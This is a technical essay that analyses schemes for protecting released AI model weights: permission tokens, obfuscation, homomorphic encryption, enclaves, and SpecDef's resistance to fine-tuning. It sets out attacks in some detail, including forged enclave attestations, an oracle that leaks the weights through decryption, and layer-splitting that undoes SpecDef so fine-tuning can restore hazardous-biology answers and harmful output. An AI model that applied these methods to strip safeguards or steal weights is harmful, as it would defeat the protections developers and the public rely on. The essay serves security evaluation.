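The original model can be treated as a program that has the weights W built in and computes Run(W, x), and the release as another program that computes Run′(pk, W′, x). A release scheme meets iO's three requirements, and so is an indistinguishability obfuscator for networks of that shape, if it is correct with a distance of zero, keeps the size and slowness of the release within a polynomial limit, and is secure in the changed game. Conversely, a developer who has iO for general programs can apply it to Run(W, x) and get a scheme that is secure in the game.

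Restricting the task to neural networks does not make it much easier. For bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND and 1 − a computes NOT, so a ReLU network can imitate any logic circuit. A scheme that worked for all ReLU networks with binary inputs would therefore give iO for all circuits.

Even a rounding difference violates the requirement of identical outputs. If a developer shuffles a model's hidden units, the computer adds the same numbers in a different order, and rounding can change the last digit of the result. The two versions then compute slightly different functions, so iO gives no guarantee for them. The developer would have to use arithmetic in which the order of addition does not affect the result.

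iO does hide any difference between equivalent programs. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) shows that this is as much as any obfuscator can hide for a program of a given size. Suppose an equally large program P computes the same function and conceals its workings better than any other. An attacker cannot tell the obfuscated original from an obfuscated P, so anything he learns from the first he could also learn from the second. He could have obfuscated P himself, so the obfuscated original reveals nothing that P does not.

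However, the best program may conceal very little. The standard form of the toy model satisfies the definition of iO perfectly, because equivalent networks of this kind have the same standard form. Yet it reveals every weight that affects the output. For a large model, iO would probably hide much more, but nobody has shown that it would hide the original weights in a useful sense. iO also doesn't prevent a user from running the model without permission, copying the whole program or training an imitation on its answers.

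### Why learnable functions cannot be copy-protected

Anyone can copy an ordinary file, obfuscated or not. Cryptographers who study copy protection therefore ask whether a developer could encode a program in a quantum state, since no physical machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The buyer receives one state and can use it to run the program. He breaks the protection if he produces two working programs from it.

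Aaronson (2009), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, observed that quantum copy-protection is impossible for a learnable function, one that an efficient algorithm can reconstruct from queries. The buyer runs the protected program on the algorithm's queries and gives it the answers. The algorithm then outputs an ordinary program for the same function, which the buyer can copy freely. Measuring a quantum state normally disturbs it, but if the protected program gives the right answer with near certainty, the buyer can read each answer and restore the state almost perfectly.

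A function must be unlearnable to be copy-protected, but being unlearnable does not guarantee that it can be. Under certain hardness assumptions, *Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2021) constructs functions that nobody can copy-protect, even though nobody can efficiently learn them from queries. However, *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (Aaronson, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows how to protect every unlearnable function if all parties can query an idealised black box, which no real program provides.

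Whether the argument covers a trained network depends on what counts as a copy. If a copy must reproduce the function exactly, the attacker needs a learner that can do that. Nobody has one for large language models, though the small ReLU networks that researchers have extracted can be learned almost exactly. If a copy only has to write code about as well as the original, distillation may be enough.

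The argument also assumes that the buyer can run the program as many times as the learner requires, so it might not apply to a program that stopped after a fixed number of answers. Software on an ordinary computer cannot enforce such a limit by itself, because the user can reset the count by restoring the file from a backup.

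## Requiring the owner's permission for each use

The OML design requires a signature made with the owner's secret key for each use of a published model. The user cannot make this signature himself, whereas he could reset a counter on his own computer. He computes a value h(x) from the input x and sends it to the owner. The owner returns the signature as a permission token p = σ(h(x), k), where k is the secret key and σ is the procedure that makes tokens. The user then runs the published model on x and p together.

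### Conditions and games

Cheng and colleagues set three conditions on the published model:

- Fidelity: with a valid token, the output differs from the original model's by at most ε_utility.
- Protection: with an invalid token, the output differs from the original's by more than ε_robust, which is larger than ε_utility.
- Overhead: a run takes at most 1 + ε_overhead times as long as a run of the original.

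The protection condition cannot hold on every input. A model that answers "no" to every yes-or-no question asked without a token is still right whenever the true answer is no. A designer should therefore require only that the condition hold on average.

Two security games cover the attacks. The model-extraction game has four steps.

1. The attacker receives the published model and can get tokens for N inputs.
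2. He returns a model of his own that needs no tokens.
3. The challenger draws a fresh input x*, which is not one of the N.
4. The attacker wins if his model's output on x* is within ε_utility of the original's.

The permission-forgery game starts the same way, but the challenger shows the attacker x* and asks for a token. The attacker wins if the published model, given x* and this token, answers within ε_utility of the original. A scheme is secure if no attacker who runs for at most time t wins either game with probability above a stated bound, which can depend on t and N. As with efficient inference, the probability of winning should be measured as the excess over what a good guesser achieves without the release.

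The choice of h decides how much the owner learns. If h(x) depends on x alone, the owner can compute it for likely prompts and look for a match. For example, if a hospital asks about a known patient and one of a few dozen diagnoses, the owner could work out which diagnosis it asked about. To prevent this, the user has to mix a random number into h and give the same number to the published model. The owner can still charge for each use when the prompt is hidden. But Cheng and colleagues also want tokens to enforce safety rules, and the owner cannot tell a request for a poison from a request for a recipe unless the user also proves something about the prompt.

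Language models produce text one word or part of a word at a time, and each step is a new run on a longer input. If the published program ran only one step per use, a long answer would need a thousand permissions. The program therefore has to contain the whole loop and check permission once per answer.

### A check the user can delete

In a digital signature scheme, the owner signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A good scheme is unforgeable, meaning that someone who has obtained signatures on messages of their choice still cannot sign a new message. The obvious design for OML makes each token a signature on h(x). The published program returns the original model's output, M(x), if the signature is valid and nothing otherwise.

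This program is secure in the forgery game, as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same h. It fails completely in the extraction game, because the weights are in the same file as the check, and an attacker who can edit the program can delete the check and keep the model.

Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check into the model's arithmetic, so that removing the check ruins the arithmetic. In one example, they replace ReLU, which is max{z, 0}, with max{z, 1 − v}, where v is 1 for a valid token and 0 for an invalid one. Without a valid token, each hidden unit then outputs at least 1. In the toy model from the first section, the hidden units receive 5 and 1 on the input 2. Neither is below 1, so the output is 12 with or without a token. On the input −2, both units receive −3, and the output without a token is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 instead of 1. An attacker could multiply the units'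 incoming weights and biases by a million and divide their outgoing weights by a million, so that the minimum of 1 hardly matters. He could also set v to 1 wherever it appears. Cheng and colleagues add ordinary code obfuscation to make the program harder to read, but concede that this gives no guarantee against a determined attacker.

### The missing step in Theorem 2

The guarantee claimed in Theorem 2 relies on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The developer writes a program C that returns M(x) if the signature is valid and useless output otherwise, then publishes the obfuscated version, iO(C).

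Suppose an attacker finds a token that makes the published program answer a fresh input well. Obfuscation preserves the program's function, so C would give the same answer. C answers well only if the signature is valid, so the attacker has forged a signature. The proof also requires that the useless output not happen to be a good answer and that nobody can find two inputs with the same h.

The argument against extraction has a more serious problem. Cheng and colleagues compare C with a program C₁ that computes the same function but mixes the check into the model's arithmetic. Under iO, no efficient attacker can tell iO(C) from iO(C₁), so a method that strips the check from iO(C) would also work on iO(C₁). Cheng and colleagues conclude that this contradicts indistinguishability.

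The contradiction does not follow, because indistinguishability means that an attack succeeds about equally often on both programs. If it recovers the model from iO(C) 90 per cent of the time, it should recover the model from iO(C₁) about 90 per cent of the time. There would be a contradiction only if the attack failed on iO(C₁). Cheng and colleagues do not prove that it fails there, and say only that the separation is "obfuscated by construction". This assumes that some program with the check mixed in resists extraction, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish.

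In their work on best-possible obfuscation, Goldwasser and Rothblum show that an attacker learns no more from iO(C) than from any program of the same size that computes the same function. Theorem 2 therefore holds if some such program resists extraction, but Cheng and colleagues do not show that one exists.

### Closing the gap

The developer could close the gap by assuming virtual black-box obfuscation, a stronger form in which reading the published code helps an attacker no more than querying it. An attacker without tokens would then get only useless output. Barak and colleagues proved that this form of obfuscation is impossible for programs in general, so the developer would have to assume that it is possible for models with a token check.

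Another way is to keep iO and change the check. In the simplest version, a single token, a random n-bit secret s, unlocks the model for every input. The developer computes v = G(s), where G is a generator like the one in the first section that stretches n bits to 2n. The program C contains v. Given an input x and a submitted token p, it returns M(x) if G(p) = v, and a fixed useless output otherwise. Suppose an attacker has iO(C) but no token. The proof modifies the program in three steps and shows that the attacker's chance of extracting the model barely changes.

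1. Replace v with a truly random string of 2n bits. If this changed the attacker's success noticeably, he could be used to tell G's output from random strings, which the hardness assumption on G rules out.
2. There are 2²ⁿ strings of that length, and G can produce at most 2ⁿ of them. Except with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, the random v is therefore a string that G cannot produce. No token then opens the program, so C returns the useless output on every input.
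3. Replace C with a program Z of the same size that contains no model and always returns the useless output. C and Z now compute the same function, so by iO the attacker cannot tell which one the developer obfuscated.

An attacker who could extract the model from the real release could therefore extract it about as often from a program that doesn't contain it. The comparison works because Z reveals nothing about the model, whereas C₁ might reveal all of it.

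In this version, a customer who posts s on the internet lets everyone use the model. To make each token work for only one input, the proof has to repeat these steps for every possible value of h(x), and a 256-bit h has 2²⁵⁶ values. Small errors add up over that many steps, so iO and the other tools need a much larger security margin than usual.

Authorised answers complicate the proof further, because Z would have to output them too. If customers choose their prompts before the release, the proof can build the N answers into Z. In the extraction game, the attacker chooses the prompts after the release, which requires a harder proof. Even with a complete proof, iO would remain far too slow for a language model.

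### Calculating on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy scheme, the secret key is an odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds it to a small random even number and a random multiple of the key. The bit 1 could become 5 × 1,001 + 6 + 1 = 5,012 or 8 × 1,001 + 4 + 1 = 8,013. To decrypt, the owner divides by 1,001 and reads an odd remainder as 1 and an even one as 0.

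Someone without the key can multiply the two ciphertexts to get 40,161,156. Dividing this by the key leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the product decrypts to 1 × 1 = 1. The sum of the ciphertexts leaves a remainder of 12, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the result of 1 + 1 without the carry. Addition and multiplication of bits are enough to build any logic circuit.

The remainders contain noise that grows with each multiplication. Squaring the product would give 35 × 35 = 1,225, which is more than the key. The remainder would be 224, and the owner would read 0 instead of 1. Practical schemes therefore pause to refresh the ciphertexts, which is one reason they are slow.

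In the FHE version of OML, the owner encrypts the weights and publishes them with a description of the network's arithmetic. The user encrypts his input with a public key, runs the network on his own machine and sends the encrypted answer to the owner with a permission token. The owner then decrypts the answer. The encryption hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

Cheng and colleagues say the overhead is often 1,000 to 100,000 times ordinary computation. On the A100 GPUs used to test TaylorMLP, Llama-3-8B took 31 seconds to generate 1,000 tokens. With this overhead, the same output would take 8.6 hours to 36 days and cost about $17 to $1,700 at $2 an hour.

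The owner also has to help produce every answer, and may see it. In the first version, the user can hide the answer by adding an encrypted random number to it before sending it to the owner. The owner decrypts the sum, and the user subtracts the random number. In a second version that Cheng and colleagues describe, the owner encrypts the input as well, so a hospital would have to send its patients' records to the model's owner after all.

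But hiding the answer this way creates a security problem, because the weights and the answers are encrypted under the same key. A user could send the owner a disguised weight in place of an answer, and the owner would decrypt it. Llama 2 7B produces 32,000 scores for each token, so if the owner decrypts the full list each time, the user could get all 6.7 billion weights decrypted in about 210,000 requests.

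To prevent this, the user must prove that the ciphertext came from running the published network on the authorised input. Cheng and colleagues mention a "usage proof" only as an option. They call FHE "the perfectly secure OML construction", but its usual security proof covers attackers who see ciphertexts and omits the case where the owner decrypts whatever users send.

This design requires the user to do far more computing than an API would, and the owner must still be online. Functional encryption would let the user read the answer without the owner's help, but Cheng and colleagues report that it works only for a very small set of functions.

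### Enclaves and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, is much faster because it decrypts the weights before using them. The owner publishes an encrypted model. When a user starts the model, the enclave computes a hash of the program it is running, and the hardware signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The owner checks the signature and hash in this signed report, called an attestation, then sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave, checks each permission token and returns the answers. An attacker who deletes the token check changes the hash, so the owner does not send the key.

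Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the party who runs a chip from the one who secures it and the one who controls the data. In the cloud, a company with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect runs the chip, but in a weight release the user does. The user may be the attacker and can open the machine at any time.

Cheng and colleagues thought TEEs unsuitable for models with billions of parameters because graphics cards with enclaves were not yet commercially available. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now offers them on three generations of data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, and advertises speeds close to normal. The card also needs a host processor with a compatible enclave, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The program on the host must check a separate attestation from the card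 before trusting the card, as *PAL*M* (2026) explains. A small clinic may not own such a server, and NVIDIA's desktop AI computer lacks the feature, according to a reply on the company's developer forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

The larger problem is physical access. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built equipment for under $1,000 that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Their attacker has physical access to the server and controls its operating system. They obtained the attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false attestations, and they passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected programs. An attacker with such a key could persuade the owner of released weights to send the decryption key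 to a program that saves the decrypted weights.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that Intel's enclaves are not meant to withstand such attacks, including two earlier ones on older memory, WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair its current processors with an update. Some attacks use only software and don't require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that obtained the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan generation of server processors.

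Some services have responded by accepting only processors in data centres they trust. This makes sense if the owner and the user both trust a cloud company and the user is willing to rent a machine from it. But if the hospital wants the model in its own server room, the owner must trust the hospital not to attack the hardware. An owner can stop sending keys to a chip once an attack on it becomes known, but cannot retrieve weights that someone has already copied.

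### Keeping part of the model in an enclave

Phones and laptops usually have no enclave on the graphics chip, so schemes such as ArrowCloak give the chip disguised weights. In the simplest design, the enclave adds a secret matrix R to a weight matrix W and sends the chip W + R. The chip multiplies its input X by this sum, and the enclave subtracts XR to get XW.

A completely random R hides W well, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the enclave then has to do as much work to compute XR as it would to compute XW. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* likewise requires that, in any such scheme, preparing and removing the disguise take much less computation than the multiplication itself.

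Designers meet this demand with a simpler R. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and columns, and R is the product of two thin matrices of width eight, as in LoRA. The enclave then needs 65,536 multiplications for each vector instead of 16.8 million. But R changes only eight of the 4,096 dimensions and leaves W exposed in the rest. Other schemes change a few scattered entries, or reorder and rescale the columns, which leaves the direction of each column visible.

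Zhou and colleagues showed that all of these disguises, even when combined, share a weakness, and exploited it in three published schemes, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. Their attacker knows the public model that the owner fine-tuned to make the protected one, and sees several disguised versions because the enclave changes its secrets over time. The attacker also queries the model to get a small set of labelled examples, usually less than 1 per cent of the original training data. Together, these are enough to build a copy that performs about as well as the protected model.

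They also propose two new disguises, which on average reduced the copy's accuracy to what an attacker could achieve with only black-box access. But they tested them only against their existing attack, and an attacker who knew about the new disguises would adapt. They do not claim that the disguises are secure in general. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) finds another flaw in schemes that save time by preparing their random masks in advance. An attacker can exploit this flaw by combining information from several queries.

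Cheng and colleagues propose a different mixture, Melange, which puts some layers in an enclave or under FHE and protects the others with ordinary obfuscation. They estimate the cost of an attack as the price per query times the number of queries needed to relearn the protected layers, plus the cost of training, and describe the result as a provable lower bound. But they take the number of queries from the kind of learning theory behind Theorem 3, which doesn't establish a minimum number of queries for a clever attacker.

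### Trust, cost and offline use

| Option | What the owner has to trust | Cost to the user | Offline use |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Its own servers | Price per query | No |
| Signature check on a readable model | Users not to edit the program | Almost none | Yes, once the user deletes the check |
| iO | Several hardness assumptions and an unproved extraction step | Too slow to run | No, each input needs a token |
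| FHE | A hardness assumption and proofs of correct use | 1,000 to 100,000 times the computing | No, the owner decrypts each answer |
| Whole model in an enclave | The chip makers, and users not to attack the hardware | A special server, near-normal speed | Possible after attestation |
| Part of the model in an enclave | The same, and a disguise that nobody can undo | Moderate slowdown, ordinary graphics chip | Possible after attestation |

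OML's tokens are poorly suited to offline use. Each depends on the input, so a user cannot collect tokens before he knows what he will ask. An enclave can avoid this problem because the program inside it can count queries by itself, as Cheng and colleagues mention. The owner could sell 10,000 answers in advance and send the key once. The hardware would have to protect the count across restarts, or the user could reset the count.

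An enclave is therefore the only option in the table that offers real control over offline use at a reasonable speed. But the longer a machine stays offline in the user's hands, the more time he has to attack it. If the weights cost millions of dollars to train, an enclave that can be broken with skill and $1,000 of equipment will not deter a competitor. It may still be enough for a model whose licence costs less than the attack, or for customers who would lose more from a lawsuit than they could gain by copying.

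### Assumptions that have to last

Every cryptographic option also depends on mathematics in which someone may find weaknesses after the release. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so systems that used the affected algorithms were never as secure as their designers believed.

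The two companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST has approved and that are meant to withstand quantum computers. Even so, both companies moved up their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

If the encryption were broken, a developer could not re-encrypt weights that other people had already downloaded, as a server operator could with data on its own servers. A broken signature scheme would be just as damaging. The public key that checks tokens is built into every copy of the published program, so anyone who could forge signatures could unlock every copy.

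Choosing a newer algorithm does not remove the risk, because researchers have had less time to attack it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack, found in 2026 using the model Claude Mythos Preview, affected no production system. A developer who had already released a model with HAWK tokens would have been unable to replace them.

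The security of FHE is similarly in doubt. It rests on learning with errors (LWE), but fast FHE schemes usually rely on Ring-LWE, a variant with extra algebraic structure. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm whose running time on some versions of Ring-LWE grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found no practical danger to the NIST standards. Even for the smallest versions, the attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

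Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack needs an extremely large ring degree, a measure of the size of the structured part, whereas the standards use 256 to 1,024. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that ordinary LWE apparently remains unbroken, but that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He adds that the large constants that make such attacks impractical often shrink.

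FHE schemes commonly use ring degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands, so the new algorithm may matter more for them than for the standards. This does not mean that anyone can break FHE, but a developer whose weights must stay secret for 20 years has a reason to prefer ordinary LWE, even though it would make a very slow scheme even slower. The best-known construction of iO has a similar weakness, because one of its four assumptions concerns elliptic curves and would fail against a large quantum computer.

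The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises designers to choose the highest practical security level, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to make each scheme easy to replace. A developer who publishes weights can follow only the first two parts of this advice. For example, the developer can encrypt a download under two unrelated ciphers, so that an attacker must break both, and can require two kinds of signature on each token. Neither measure helps if the attacker reads the weights out of an enclave while the model is running.

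## Making released weights slow to fine-tune

A permission scheme controls who can run a model, but a developer who is happy for anyone to run it may still want to stop people from training away its refusals. One approach is to publish weights that give the same outputs as the originals but are slow to fine-tune.

### One function, many sets of weights

A function-preserving reparameterisation changes a model's weights without changing any of its outputs. Rescaling the toy model's units and shuffling an MLP layer are examples. The simplest case uses a two-layer linear model, y = UVx. For any invertible matrix S, the developer can publish V′ = SV and U′ = US⁻¹, and the output is still US⁻¹SVx = UVx.

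The two versions can behave very differently in training. Suppose the model has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and U and V are both the identity matrix, so each output copies its input. Someone fine-tunes it on two examples, so that the input (1, 0) gives (1.01, 0) and the input (0, 1) gives (0, 2). If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors and the learning rate is 0.25, three steps of gradient descent raise output 2 from 1 to 1.998 and output 1 from 1 to 1.009.

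Now let S be the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The weight into hidden unit 1 becomes 100 and the weight out of it becomes 0.01, so a change to the outgoing weight has 100 times as much effect. At a learning rate of 0.25, output 1 jumps from 1 to 26 in one step, and further steps make it worse. The trainer has to reduce the learning rate below about 0.0002. At 0.0001, output 2 needs about 13,000 steps to reach 1.99.

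The cause is curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its largest singular value gives the curvature in the most curved direction. Gradient descent is unstable in that direction if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. In the example, S raises the largest curvature at the start of training from about 2 to about 10,000.

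*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, a reparameterisation that multiplies the list of weights by a matrix A has the same effect on gradient descent as multiplying every gradient with respect to the original weights by P = A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ. In the example, P makes the steps on unit 1's incoming weight 10,000 times smaller and those on its outgoing weight 10,000 times larger. If A is a rotation, P is the identity matrix, so training proceeds as before.

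Transformers allow the same kind of rescaling. An attention layer compares vectors by multiplying "queries" by "keys", so a developer can divide all the query weights by 24 and multiply all the key weights by 24 without changing any output. Rosati and colleagues did this to a model with 6.9 billion parameters and then fine-tuned it on questions about hazardous biology. The median number of updates needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy on the training questions rose from 125 to 225. The slowdown is modest, and an attacker can undo the rescaling with one pass over the query and key weights.

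### How SpecDef raises the curvature

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, is the convergence-rate control method that Rosati and colleagues published in February 2026. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. SpecDef picks a few weight matrices, multiplies the largest singular values of each by a large number α, and inserts an extra linear layer after each one to shrink the same directions by the same factor.

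For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 2 might become one that stretches them by 3,000 and 2. The compensating layer multiplies the first direction by 0.001 and leaves the other unchanged, so the two together compute the same function as the original matrix. The extra layer is needed because, with most activation functions, the next existing layer could not undo the scaling. It could with ReLU if the factors were positive and applied to single units, but not with GELU or SiLU.

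The compensating layer now receives a signal that is α times larger in the chosen directions, so a tiny change to its weights has a large effect on the output. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting curvature. A block of the Hessian that involves two layers contains the weight matrix W between them as a factor, and the largest curvature is at least

a · σ(W) · c · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂.

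Here σ(W) is W's largest singular value, a and c are singular values of the factors on either side, and the angles measure how closely the directions stretched by the factors align. If those directions are at right angles, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. SpecDef therefore inflates several singular values in several layers, which improves the chance that some of the corresponding directions align.

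The developer tries to choose an α that makes training diverge at any learning rate high enough to teach the model something. To do this, the developer first finds the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns. Many language models learn nothing below about 10⁻⁶ because the updates are too small, which suggests an α of about 10⁶, although smaller values often worked in tests.

Preparing ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss takes less than 15 seconds. The protected models' scores on standard tests changed by at most one point, even with α set to a billion. But users have to store and run the extra layers. When Rosati and colleagues protected every layer of a small model, it grew from 360 million parameters to 876 million. They also tried quantising a protected model as an attack, and found that this destroyed its numerical stability. An honest user who needs to compress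 the model to fit on a laptop would presumably have the same problem.

### Whether the formulas set a minimum number of steps

Rosati and colleagues connect curvature to training time using two standard formulas. L is an upper limit on the curvature, r is the distance from the released weights to a solution, and k is the number of steps. For ordinary gradient descent to reach a point where the gradient is at most ε, they give

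k ≥ (Lr)² / ε².

For Nesterov's method, a faster variant, to bring a convex loss to within ε of its minimum, they give

k ≥ √(2Lr² / ε) − 1.

Each formula gives a number of steps k that is enough to guarantee that the method reaches the target, although the "≥" sign makes it look like a required minimum. The method may get there much sooner. Raising L therefore increases the number of steps needed for that guarantee, but an attacker may still finish soon.

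The two-output model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an attacker cares only about output 1 and trains only the weight out of hidden unit 1. After the rescaling, L is 10,000 and the weight has to move from 0.01 to 0.0101, so r is 0.0001. By the second formula, 19 steps are enough to reduce the loss to a hundredth of its starting value, but a single step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001 reaches the target exactly.

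The formula also gives 19 steps for the original weights, with L = 1 and r = 0.01. The rescaling multiplied the curvature by 10,000 but divided the distance by 100, so Lr² stayed the same. Only output 2 became slower to train, because its weights kept their old scale while hidden unit 1 required a lower learning rate. High curvature thus slows an attacker when the skill he wants lies in directions other than the sharply curved ones, but the formulas don't establish that the skill lies in those other directions.

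Optimisation theory also has true lower bounds. Rosati and colleagues mention that no method using only gradients can improve on Nesterov's rate. But that result concerns the hardest problems in a large class, and an attacker faces one particular loss, which may be much easier to minimise.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to earlier work on the condition number, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. A high condition number makes the usual upper bound on the remaining error shrink slowly, but the error itself may shrink fast. Rosati and colleagues also accept, in their October paper, that a formula of this type cannot certify resistance. A certificate would have to limit an attacker's progress at every point along every path the attacker could take.

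SpecDef therefore provably preserves the model's outputs and, if the directions align, provably raises its curvature. The evidence that it slows an attacker is experimental.

### The relearning experiment

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each defence was meant to keep the model from answering WMDP-bio, multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The attacker fine-tuned the model to bring its score back above 60 per cent, using the common optimiser AdamW at five learning rates, with three runs at each. For SpecDef, they started from a model whose knowledge had been suppressed with the unlearning method ELM, then multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by 10,000.

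Each entry below gives the average number of steps until the run reached 60 per cent, ruined the model or ran out of time, followed by the final score. As before, a model counts as ruined if its perplexity has doubled.

| Model | Starting score | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no defence | 48% | 93 (61%) | 20 (63%) | 10 (61%) |
| ELM | 20% | 120 (61%) | 23 (62%) | 20 (67%) |
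| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 30 (63%) | 33 (65%) |
| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 66 (64%) | 66 (62%) |
| Deep Ignorance, trained on filtered data | 41% | – | 510 (48%) | 126 (62%) |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20% | 10, ruined (20%) | 10, ruined (19%) | 10, ruined (20%) |

At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise and TAR seemed to resist fine-tuning, since the runs ended after 510 steps without reaching 60 per cent. At the two higher rates in the table, both failed within about 70 steps. Testing at a single learning rate could therefore have made either look strong. Only SpecDef resisted fine-tuning at every rate. The ELM row is the proper control for SpecDef, because the two models differ only in the reparameterisation.

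In this experiment, however, SpecDef made training fail within ten steps rather than slowing it down. An attacker will respond by trying a smaller learning rate, and the lowest rate in the table is 10⁻⁶. The argument against going lower is that models stop learning below some minimum rate. That minimum depends partly on how precisely the computer stores the weights, because coarse rounding erases small updates. An attacker who stores the weights more precisely can therefore use a smaller learning rate.

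The multiplier must also be large enough, because a moderate one can help the attacker. Without protection, LoRA fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ took 580 steps to reach the target. With α at 1,000, it took an average of 16 steps and reached 67 per cent, although at least one run ruined the model. At 10,000, every run ruined it. Rosati and colleagues explain that inflating the singular values also enlarges the gradients, so training speeds up until it becomes unstable.

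The safe value of α varies with the task. An α of 10,000 stopped the biology attack on Llama at every learning rate. But when the attacker trained the model to give harmful answers, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, runs with the same α ended after an average of 13 steps, with an average harmfulness score of 62 per cent. The unprotected model needed 293 steps to reach that score. At least one of the runs ruined the model, but α had to rise to a million before every run did. A developer who tunes α on one harmful task could therefore make the model easier to train on another.

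Rosati and colleagues also tried Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon, three optimisers that adjust to curvature. Muon worked best. With α at 1,000 and its highest learning rate, it reached the target in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 for the unprotected model. With α at 100,000, every Muon run ruined the model.

### How an informed attacker regains speed

SpecDef has no secret key. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can multiply each compensating layer back into the matrix it compensates for, which restores the original weights. They did not try to hide the extra layers because they prove that hiding them would not be enough.

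The proof has two parts. Theorem 7 shows that changes that preserve the model's outputs can raise curvature without limit only by increasing the singular values of some weight matrix. It assumes a feed-forward network with inputs of bounded size, and activation functions that barely expand distances and have similarly limited first and second derivatives. The Hessian of such a network is built from products of weight matrices and other factors, and these assumptions bound the other factors.

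Let M be the largest singular value in any of the network's n layers. By Theorem 8, the attacker can insert at most (k − 1)n linear layers to get a network with the same outputs in which no singular value exceeds M^(1/k).

The attacker can write each weight matrix as a product of k matrices that share the stretching equally. A stretch by a factor of 1,000,000 becomes two stretches of 1,000 or three of 100. To bring the largest singular value down from M to s, the attacker needs about log M / log s layers in place of each original one. If the developer squares M, the attacker only has to double the number of layers.

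Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with one protected layer and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the factor α^(1/k) that remains after the attacker adds layers and the number of steps the attacker then needs to reach 60 per cent on the biology questions.

| Layers added | α = 10⁵ | α = 10⁶ | α = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000: ruined | 1,000,000: ruined | 1,000,000,000: ruined |
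| 1 | 316: 130 steps | 1,000: ruined | 31,623: ruined |
| 2 | 46: 80 steps | 100: 100 steps | 1,000: ruined |
| 3 | 18: 30 steps | 32: 30 steps | 178: 30 steps |

The attack succeeded every time the remaining factor was 316 or less and failed every time it was 1,000 or more. Without protection, the same model took 80 steps. Three extra layers were enough to undo a multiplier of a billion.

SpecDef is harder to undo when it covers the whole model, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply together. On SmolLM2-360M, the attacker needed about four times as many parameters when α was 100,000, six times as many when it was a million and ten times as many when it was ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take about two hours. In the earlier cost comparison, multiplying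 the $200 fine-tuning bill by ten would raise it to $2,000, still far below the $40,000 cost of turning to a weaker open model.

Theorem 8 limits the singular values of each layer, but the layers' stretches can still compound, so the claim that the enlarged model trains fast rests partly on experiments. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the attack works on any method that maximises the time harmful training takes, but their theorems cover only methods that preserve the model's outputs and work by raising curvature without limit. They dismiss the alternatives, such as trapping the attacker in a poor local minimum, by citing evidence that such traps are rare, hard to find and easy to escape.

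### Secret coordinates

Choi's scheme, described in a course report at MIT, adds the secret key that SpecDef lacks. The developer uses the key to pick a function-preserving reparameterisation at random. An authorised user can undo it, make an edit in the original coordinates and redo it. Everyone else has to edit the weights as published. Security rests on an edit-forgery game:

1. The challenger draws a model and a secret key, which selects a reparameterisation.
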